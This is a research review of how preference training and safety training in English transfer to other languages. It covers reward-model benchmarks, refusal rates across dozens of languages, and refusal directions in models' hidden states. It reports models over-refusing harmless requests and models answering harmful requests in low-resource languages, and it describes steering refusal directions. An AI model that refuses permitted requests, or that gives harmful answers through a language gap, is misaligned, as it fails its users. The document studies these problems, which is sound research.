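| Language | Hong and colleagues' translation (%) | Gureja and colleagues' translation (%) |
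|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 81.3 |
| Korean | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Chinese | 72.1 | 79.8 |

GPT-4o scored 86.7 percent on the English original in Hong and colleagues' test, so about half of its apparent drop in Chinese disappears with Gureja and colleagues' translation. The two teams used slightly different sets of items, which may explain some of the difference. Their results differ most in reasoning, where Hong and colleagues' English-trained 3-billion-parameter models lost 16 to 23 points outside English, while the ten best evaluators in Gureja and colleagues' test lost an average of 2.3.

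Both answers in every pair are translations, so the test cannot show whether a reward model prefers translated text to natural text, however good the translations are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested GPT-4o for this preference in 30 languages. They gave it human-written text alongside a version that had been machine-translated into another language and back. They measured how often GPT-4o chose the machine-translated version, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-4o rarely chose it in high-resource languages but did so much more often in low-resource ones. It also tended to favour text that was easier to predict from its English translation.

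A reward model with this bias could push an assistant towards stilted, English-sounding Swahili and still do well on a translated benchmark. Not every reward model has the bias. The one Dang and colleagues used for Aya usually ranked machine-translated answers lower, but those answers came from a different model and may have been worse in other ways.

### Does English training disturb the model less?

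Hong and colleagues have a different explanation for the English lead. They argue that training on English changes a multilingual model's internal representations least, and so preserves more of what it already knows about other languages. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, took the final hidden state for each (a long list of numbers that encodes the text), and stacked the five into a matrix. They then calculated

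f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix, largest first. If all five hidden states point in the same direction, f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, f is 0.2. A rise in f during training means that the model has come to represent the five languages more alike.

The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original chat models, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's target-language versions also tended to be less accurate than its English version by a wider margin. Hong and colleagues conclude that training in other languages erases distinctions that a reward model needs.

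This fits the averages but doesn't explain why English-trained models were so much worse at Chinese chat. Errors in the translated data could also have caused both the larger changes and the lower accuracy. A high f may not be harmful, because a reward model that represented a passage identically in every language would give it the same score in every language, as transfer requires. Hong and colleagues did not test whether directly altering the representations changed accuracy, so their evidence is only a correlation across a few models.

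### Training an assistant on the scores

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the reward models were useful for training. They translated 10,000 prompts into each of the four languages and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers and trained Qwen on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 translated prompts.

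The English reward model improved Qwen in all four languages. It did better than the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally well in Chinese.

The paper gives two incompatible figures for the improvement in win rate. Its introduction reports an average gain of 9.5 percent across the four languages, but its results section reports that the largest gain was 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. An average cannot be higher than the largest value, so the two figures cannot both be percentage points. The second figure is more specific, and if it is right, the average gain was below 9.3 points.

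### The drop across 23 languages

Gureja and colleagues tested 23 existing evaluators: reward models that output a score, DPO-tuned models used for their implicit reward, and LLM judges. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 23.

| Evaluator | Kind | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Hebrew | Average of all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
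| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | 77.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 79.8 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 76.2 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | Reward model | 75.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Implicit reward | 72.1 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 68.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 74.8 | 65.7 | 61.9 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 66.9 |

LLM judges scored an average of 3 points lower in other languages than in English, while the other two kinds of reward model scored more than 8 points lower. The largest drop was 6 points among the judges and more than 13 for each of the other kinds. The judges' accuracy also varied less across languages. Gemma 2 9B and the URM reward model are about the same size and have almost the same average accuracy, but Gemma's accuracy varied by less than 4 points between languages and URM's by nearly 16.

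Size or base model, rather than how reward models work, may explain why they transfer worse. Several judges were much larger than any of the reward models, and many had a different base model. Llama 3.1 8B allows a closer comparison, because Gureja and colleagues tested it as a judge and URM is built on it. As a judge, its accuracy varied by about 8 points between languages, half as much as URM's. But it averaged only 64 percent, against URM's 76, and accuracy closer to chance has less room to vary.

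The reward models lost the most accuracy on chat. URM lost 21 points there, compared with 7 in reasoning and 3 in safety. GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 points in chat. Hong and colleagues' English-trained models were also weakest on chat in Chinese. Chat plausibly transfers less well because good answers differ in tone and completeness, while a program is right or wrong in any language.

Translation quality again explains part of the drop. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They also had native speakers check a sample of the pairs in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80 to 87 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly when they preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. After the team corrected the data and discussed these cases with them, agreement rose to 94 to 98 percent.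 Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain losses of 10 points or more, at least in those three languages.

Besides translated RewardBench questions, the benchmark includes a task in which models pick the better of two translations, for German and Chinese. Ratings from human translators determine the correct choice. URM scored 79.8 percent on this task, close to GPT-4o's 82.5. This suggests that English-trained reward models can recognise good German and Chinese, though judging a translation against its source is a narrower task than judging an open-ended answer.

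### The language of the prompt

A reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer, and some of the loss comes from the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the implicit reward of their English-tuned Llama 3 with a reward model trained on people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users of many languages compare chatbots. The table shows how often each agreed with GPT-4o.

| Evaluator | Language of the prompt | Agreement on English answers (%) | Agreement on Spanish, Russian, German and French answers (%) |
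|---|---|---|---|
| English implicit reward | English | 71 | 61 to 69 |
| English implicit reward | Same as the answer | 71 | 54 to 57 |
| Chatbot Arena reward model | – | 65 | 61 to 63 |

The first row gives the best results, but it requires an English version of every prompt. The second row is a fairer measure of how well the English reward transfers to a user who writes in Spanish, and its accuracy there was little better than chance. The Chatbot Arena model was less accurate in English but lost only 2 to 4 points in the other languages, which suggests that real multilingual preferences help. But it also had a different base model, and each figure is based on only 100 pairs, so it could be off by almost 10 points.

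### Languages with very little text

Neither benchmark includes languages as poorly resourced as Bodo or Santali, which are spoken in India. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open reward models, both built on Llama 3, in these two languages and in Manipuri and Odia. It used pairs from three English preference datasets, translated and then corrected by hand.

Averaged over the datasets and both reward models, accuracy was 53 percent in Bodo, 52 in Santali, 51 in Manipuri and 55 in Odia, so training an assistant on the models' scores in these languages would be close to training it on random choices. In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The larger reward model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45 against −3.64), which would reward the harmful answer in training.

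Ghosal and colleagues improved the scores without retraining the reward models. Their method, RELIC, adds examples from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, to the prompt. Each example pairs a good answer with a bad one, and a separate search model picks the pairs that help the reward model tell good answers from bad. Average accuracy rose to 64 percent in Bodo, 65 in Santali, 63 in Manipuri and 69 in Odia. Randomly chosen examples mostly didn't help.

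The reward models could therefore judge these languages better than they did by default. However, RELIC still needs some target-language answers labelled good or bad to train its search model, and the reward models still misjudge about a third of the pairs when using it.

### Scores of newer models

Newer evaluators are considerably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CroCo, reported these results on M-RewardBench in May 2026, alongside the 2024 scores of the two GPT-4 models.

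| Evaluator | Kind | German | Spanish | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | LLM judge | 90.8 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 84.5 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | LLM judge | 79.6 | 80.7 | 78.9 |

The Skywork reward model was trained only on English preferences, but its base model, Qwen3, is multilingual. It now beats GPT-4 Turbo by almost 5 points. Its accuracy is 90 to 91 percent in six western European languages and averages about 87 percent in the rest. For Qwen3.6, the gap between these two groups of languages is less than a point.

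These scores may overstate the newer models' accuracy. The English originals have been public since 2024, so developers could have tuned their models towards them, deliberately or not. One answer in each pair is also fairly clearly better, which is often not the case with two answers from the same assistant. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites a case in which GPT-4o and people hardly agreed on quality (a kappa of 0.03).

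A weaker judge can also change the result of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues had both Qwen3.6 and Magistral compare the 3-billion-parameter Aya model before and after CroCo training. Qwen3.6 judged the trained model better in all seven languages, while Magistral judged it slightly worse in Danish and English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* recommends checking both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before use.

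### Accurate rankings with uneven scores

An evaluator can be highly accurate on pairs of answers and still give scores that are unsafe to use alone. Developers often set a threshold and discard any answer that scores below it, for example to filter out harmful text. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators score lower-resource languages more generously, and they tested the effect of applying one threshold to every language, set at each evaluator's median score.

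On safety prompts, a Skywork reward model from 2024 ranked 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But 23 percent of the English answers passed the score threshold, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, still scored +3.57 in Ukrainian translation and passed, while the English original scored −4.51 and failed.

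Newer judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. The largest difference in pass rates between languages was 43 points for the reward models, 33 for Qwen3-32B and 20 for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Skywork model's average scores for EuroLLM's answers differed by less than a point across seven European languages, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6 points. This is encouraging, but the answers were not translations of one another, so the model could have scored worse answers in one language too generously.

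Best-of-n and DPO avoid the problem as long as they compare answers in the same language, because only the ranking of those answers matters. For filters, Zhou and colleagues corrected the scores by a fixed amount for each language, which reduced the differences in pass rates by 61 percent on average. The remaining differences arose because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because the bias varies from one answer to the next.

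## Refusals in languages absent from safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English usually makes it refuse more often in other languages too, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment English training had almost no effect outside English, and in another it often worked better than training in the user's own language. Most tests report a *harmful-answer rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero, so the more careful tests also count refusals of harmless requests.

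### Training on English refusals alone

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on English examples of good responses to harmful requests. They then repeated the tuning on those examples plus translations of them into nine other languages. The table gives the harmful-answer rates. The low-resource languages are Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu.

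| Version of Llama 2 7B | English (%) | Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish (%) | Five low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| Instruction tuning in English | 43 | 71 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning in English | 60 | 70 | 79 |
| Instruction tuning in all ten languages | 52 | 59 | 71 |
| Meta's chat model | 30 | 37 | 57 |

English examples halved the rate in English, lowered it slightly in the four other high-resource languages and did not help in the low-resource ones. Examples in all ten languages still helped the low-resource languages least. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of pretraining text. As evidence, they tuned a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and its rate was 2.4 points lower in low-resource languages. But it was also 2.4 points lower in high-resource ones, so the gap did not narrow.

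The tuning was weak, which may explain some of the poor transfer. These rates exclude irrelevant answers, which made up 55 percent of answers in English and 76 percent of those in low-resource languages after English instruction tuning. The model had barely learned to follow instructions in any language, so it had little general ability for refusals to build on.

The more recent *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) started from much more capable models. It took versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests and trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. The training data had 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages, and the test had 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table shows average harmful-answer rates for English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish ("western") and for Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian,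 Polish, Slovak and Slovenian ("eastern").

| Training data | 8B, western (%) | 8B, eastern (%) | 70B, western (%) | 70B, eastern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six western languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. It also cut harmful output on two multilingual tests of toxic text from about 20 percent to under 5 percent.

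Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English alone is not enough. Their larger model supports this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 20 percent of requests in Slovenian and 14 percent in Slovak. Part of that shortfall may be due to less data, because the 12-language run had 12 times as many examples. They also write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates of harmful answers for both models, but their figures for the 8-billion-parameter model contradict this. Its overall rate was 3.5 percent after training on all 12 languages and 2.5 percent after English alone.

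They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. English was the best training language. In seven of the 11 other languages, training on English left fewer harmful answers than training on the same number of examples in the test language. Transfer from other languages to English was poor. After training on Latvian, the model still gave harmful answers to 35 percent of English requests.

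The smaller model's good results may come partly from replying in English. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model almost always kept to the user's language. One stock English refusal is probably easier to learn than a refusal in each language. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the released models tested, declines nearly everything with the same English sentence. A user who reads only Slovak still gets no answer to the request, but won't know why.

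These results look far better than those of Shen and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different things. The Llama 3.1 models could already follow instructions in many languages, and Meta had once trained them to refuse. A few thousand English examples may have revived refusals from that earlier training, which possibly included data in several languages. Shen and colleagues were trying to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. No one has yet taught a modern base model with no safety training to refuse using only English examples.

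Results also vary by model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports on models given safety training only in high-resource languages. On a multilingual set of harmful requests, the harmful-answer rate was 3.9 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 23.4 percent for Qwen3 8B.

### Refusal rates of released models

Developers rarely disclose which languages their safety data covers. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta did not disclose this for Llama 2's chat model. A gap in refusals between languages in a released model therefore shows how well the model protects its users, but not how far English training transfers.

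Early tests showed large safety gaps between languages. *All Languages Matter* found in 2023 that four widely used models were less safe in every other language tested than in English. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmful-answer rate was at most 2 percent in nine high-resource languages and between 25 and 38 percent in nine low-resource ones.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They produced variants of 200 harmful requests in 60 languages, and made harmless counterparts by replacing the harmful details with innocent ones and keeping the rest of the wording. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

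| Language | Llama, harmful answers (%) | Llama, harmless requests refused (%) | Olmo, harmful answers (%) | Olmo, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| French | 7.2 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 8.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| German | 10.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Swahili | 16.8 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| Turkish | 29.2 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 0.9 |
| Bengali | 30.8 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
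| Korean | 30.7 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 1.1 |
| Georgian | 21.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Welsh | 10.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The Turkish, Bengali and Korean rows are the most informative because the models answered far more harmful requests in these languages and refused almost no harmless ones. They seem to have become less inclined to refuse anything. If they had simply found it harder to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, they should have made more mistakes of both kinds. The refusal figures for harmless requests are probably too high in every language, because safety experts agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked.

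Olmo 3 has the widest gap between languages, with 1.3 percent in English and an average of 21.5 percent in the others. Its tuning may also be the closest to English-only among these models. *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers' report, gives English as the intended language of the reasoning version, but the safety data may still have included other languages.

Other models have almost no gap. Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b both averaged 0.4 percent harmful answers outside English. gpt-oss-20b also refused 32 percent of the harmless requests, but Qwen refused only 3.5 percent, so a model can be safe in dozens of languages without refusing indiscriminately. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often to the original English requests (13 percent) than to the variants in other languages (5.3 percent).

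Neuwinger and colleagues also trained several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then tested them in 16 languages left out of the training. Llama's harmful-answer rate in those 16 fell from 16.0 to 2.1 percent, nearly the same drop as in the languages it was trained on. Olmo's fell from 15.1 to 3.3 percent. Refusal can thus transfer well to new languages when the training data covers many languages. Some of the weakest languages improved less. In Zulu, the rate for Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent. Llama also refused more harmless requests in some of the untrained languages, such as Welsh, where the share it refused rose from 2.9 to 13.3 percent.

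Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) screened about 1,500 papers and reviewed 50 for *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They conclude that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to low-resource languages. They attribute this to uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety, and evaluations that ignore culture. Some of the best-known results they cite come from GPT-4, whose safety data is not public, so those results can't be used to separate these causes.

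The review also argues that translated tests miss harms specific to a culture. Neuwinger and colleagues checked this by putting local groups, institutions and events into the requests. Five of seven leading models gave fewer harmful answers to the local versions than to the generic ones. But with the rest of the wording unchanged, the two versions shared fewer than half of their failures, so a translated test does miss some problems.

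### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

Olmo's low harmful-answer rates in Georgian and Welsh probably reflect a poor understanding of those languages rather than good safety training. A model that barely understands a language often produces useless text, and Olmo refused no harmless requests in Georgian.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could summarise a task's harmful goal 99 percent of the time when the task was in English, but 10 to 48 percent of the time when it was in one of four lower-resource languages. Of the English answers that a judge marked as not harmful, 70 percent were genuine refusals. In six other languages the share was between 23 and 61 percent, and more of the answers were unusable.

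How a study defines failure can greatly change its results. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the same model gave harmful answers to only 20 percent in the same language. The studies used different requests and judges, but much of the gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues counted anything other than a refusal as a failure, which would include nonsense. In Korean, which Llama handles much better, the two studies' rates were close, at 29 and 31 percent.

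### One direction for refusal in many languages

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model lacks the ability to refuse in Yoruba or has it and doesn't use it. For that, researchers have looked at the model's hidden states as it reads a prompt. Work on English had found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction among these states:

r = mean h(harmful prompts) − mean h(harmless prompts)

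Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and position in the prompt. Broadly, the further h lies along r, the more likely the model is to refuse.

Wang and colleagues translated the prompts into 13 languages and studied models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The refusal direction computed from English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages. When they strengthened it in Gemma 2 9B, the model refused every harmful request in most languages, and the share of harmful Yoruba requests it failed to refuse fell from 58 to 28 percent. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also controlled refusal across languages, and all these directions were roughly parallel. English safety training therefore does not have to build a new refusal mechanism for each language.

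Why, then, do models refuse less in Korean than in English? Wang and colleagues' answer is that the mechanism is shared but the signal that sets it off is weaker. They measured how clearly the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups, using the silhouette score. For each prompt this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to prompts in its own group and b the average distance to prompts in the other. A score near 1 means well-separated groups and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B the average was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups, as if it had not quite classed them as harmful.

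However, the score predicts behaviour poorly. Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, yet it refused about 96 percent of harmful requests in German and 17 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts are tightly bunched, which can raise the score even when the groups are close together.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the analysis in three more such languages, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests before and after she strengthened the English refusal direction.

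| Language | Failed to refuse (%) | With the English direction strengthened (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.07 |

The English direction worked in all three languages, though only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction was nearly as effective as the English one in most cases. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that a direction is universal only if it comes from a language in which the model already refuses fairly often.

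Her results for Tajik are slightly better than that. The Tajik direction had more than half of the largest possible effect on refusals in Belarusian, and about 30 percent in English, so it must have captured something related to refusal. She also found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Her main analysis used layer 30, so both languages have some signal at layers the standard method doesn't cover.

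The method may also be unsuited to such languages. It compares harmful prompts with harmless ones to isolate refusal, so if the model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, there is little refusal to isolate. Ivanova also tested only one model and used machine translations. She checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed how much of the English direction reappears in the direction for another language:

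100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The result was below 10 percent, and sometimes negative, in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. They suggest that models encode harmful concepts in these languages but do not pass them on to the refusal mechanism. Their evidence that the models encode these concepts is thin, because it rests on the similarity between plain translations of harmful prompts and culturally adapted versions, which could be similar because they share a language and a topic. The main figures also come from a single layer, and if these languages behave like Bashkir, the signal could be stronger at other layers. They also did not measure whether the models refused.

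### Missing or not triggered?

The evidence suggests that Qwen has a refusal mechanism that works in Bashkir and Tajik, but that requests in these languages rarely trigger it. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, Qwen refused more than half of the harmful requests in both languages, so it is able to refuse in them. However, the test used only harmful requests. A strong enough push might make the model refuse harmless requests just as readily, so the result doesn't show that Qwen recognises harm in these languages.

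A model may fail to refuse a harmful request for two reasons. It may understand the request and still answer, as seems to happen with Korean in Llama 3.1 8B. The model scores 48 percent on a four-option knowledge test in Korean, well above chance, yet gave harmful answers to 31 percent of harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues' training, which included Korean, cut that to 2 percent. Or the model may understand the request too poorly to recognize the harm. This is more likely in Bashkir, and it would explain why English refusal examples did so little for Hausa and Igbo in Llama 2. In such languages, adding refusal examples may help little until the model has trained on more ordinary text.

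## Why training in one language changes behaviour in others

Refusal seems to depend on a direction in a model's hidden states that many languages share. If other tuned behaviours work the same way, English training affects other languages because it changes parts of the network that they also use. Alternatively, tuning may only bring out an ability the model already had in each language, or the transfer may come from stray non-English examples in supposedly English data.

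### What each explanation predicts

Quintin Pope proposed the shared-parts explanation in the forum discussion of InstructGPT. He suggested that reinforcement learning mostly updates abstract circuits, which he assumed to be much the same for all languages, while language-specific circuits keep translating into and out of them. Another commenter asked whether anyone had shown that tuning updates the abstract circuits.

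If Pope is right, a base model should represent a sentence and its translation similarly before any tuning. Changing those representations using English text should then change what the model writes in Spanish. Training in languages other than English should also transfer. Transfer should fail mainly in languages that the model connects poorly to the shared circuits.

If the existing-ability explanation is right, a little tuning should have a large effect without adding knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises two findings from 2024 that support this. Lin and colleagues compared models' token probabilities before and after tuning and found that most of the changes affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the content came from the untuned model. Ren and colleagues concluded that tuning connects instructions to knowledge already in the model rather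 than adding any.

But this explanation is incomplete, because making a model more likely to write "however" does not directly make it more likely to write the Korean equivalent. Something must link the two, perhaps the shared circuits Pope had in mind or a single helpful persona, as Schulman suggested. Tuning could therefore bring out existing abilities through shared circuits, so the two explanations are compatible. They would lead to different predictions only if English tuning taught a model something it could not already do in any language. Shared circuits could carry the new skill into Korean, but there would be no existing Korean ability to bring out.

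Stray examples in other languages are the easiest explanation to test, because if they cause transfer, it should disappear without them. Shaham and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 separately on 12 single-language sets with no such examples, so the Hindi set, for instance, contained no Estonian conversations. Tuning on any of the languages still greatly improved instruction-following in the others, compared with the untuned model.

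Transfer does not require stray non-English examples in the tuning data. However, non-English examples can strengthen it, as the 40 added to PaLM 2's tuning data did, and stray ones may account for some of InstructGPT's good behaviour in French.

### English words in the middle layers

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer revises a hidden state for every token, and the model converts the last one into a prediction by multiplying it by a matrix U and turning the results into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an earlier layer j:

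p_j = softmax(U · h_j)

This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese for the model to fill in. They chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so they could track the probability of both through the layers. The largest Llama 2, with 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese.

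| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Most probable version of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to a random guess | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

When translating from French to Chinese, Llama 2 arrived at the English word "flower" before the Chinese word. This could mean that the model translates everything into English and processes it in that language, but the example alone does not establish that.

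Wendler and colleagues reject that reading. They measured how much of each hidden state lies in directions that affect the choice of token, on a scale where a typical output token would score 100 percent. The score stayed at around 20 percent during the English phase and rose to only 30 percent at the end, so the logit lens could not detect most of the hidden state. They propose that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the pretraining data was English. Their tasks all had one-word answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model plans a paragraph.

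### Shared representations that affect the output

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' hidden states for 5,260 ordinary English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. A sentence's hidden state was more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated Chinese sentence, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 (whose main pretraining language is Chinese) and BLOOM (which has no dominant language).

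The language closest to the middle layers depended on the pretraining data. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words, whereas Llama's were closer to English words when it read Chinese. BLOOM's middle layers were not clearly closest to any one language.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of English more directly by training small models from scratch. They broke each model's activity down into *features*, which are patterns that respond to particular words, concepts or languages, and scored how evenly each feature responds to five languages:

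H(f) = −Σ p_l · log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's activity that comes from language l, so a feature that responds only to Arabic scores zero. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and lower again in the final layers, whether English made up 90 percent or 20 percent of the training text. A model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese had the same pattern. Shared representations therefore form without English and before any instruction tuning.

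Wu, Yu and colleagues showed that Llama 3 uses the similarity between its hidden states in different languages for one simple behaviour, setting the sentiment of its text. They subtracted the model's hidden state for "Bad" from its hidden state for "Good" and added the difference to a middle layer while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and reversing the difference made them more negative. English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, with little loss of fluency.

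Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced a whole computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer, and could change each one independently:

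- **Operation.** Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages.
- **Word.** Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **Language.** Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

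This is strong evidence that what a model says is partly separate from the language it says it in, but the example is very simple. The first swap also required setting the features to about six times their normal strength. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. The shared features were also more strongly connected to English output words, while output in other languages depended more on extra language-specific features. The researchers describe English as the default output.

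Larger models may also share more of their features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This could partly explain why the larger Llama 2 model in Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiment lost less helpfulness outside English than the smaller one.

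Models share some processing only between languages whose grammar requires it. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models match a verb to its subject in 29 languages. They copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from a prompt about "he" into a prompt about "I", and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the "he" form of the verb. Models used similar heads for languages that conjugate their verbs, but there was much less overlap with languages that don't, such as Chinese. English fell in between, and was closer to the conjugating languages in cases like "she speaks", where the verb changes, than in cases like "I speak".

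### What tuning changes

These experiments show that models have shared circuits. Pope also proposes that tuning works by changing those circuits, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Studies that compare models before and after training disagree about where the changes occur. Harrasse and colleagues trained their small model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, and its features changed most in the late layers, which handle output in a particular language. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the middle layers changed most when a model was trained on translation, and that training on more languages changed the model more.

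The different training goals may explain the disagreement. Harrasse and colleagues were improving a model's command of one language it handled poorly, which should mostly involve language-specific parts of the model. Training on many languages at once is more likely to change the parts that those languages share. Neither experiment used English instructions, so neither shows what happens when a base model becomes an assistant.

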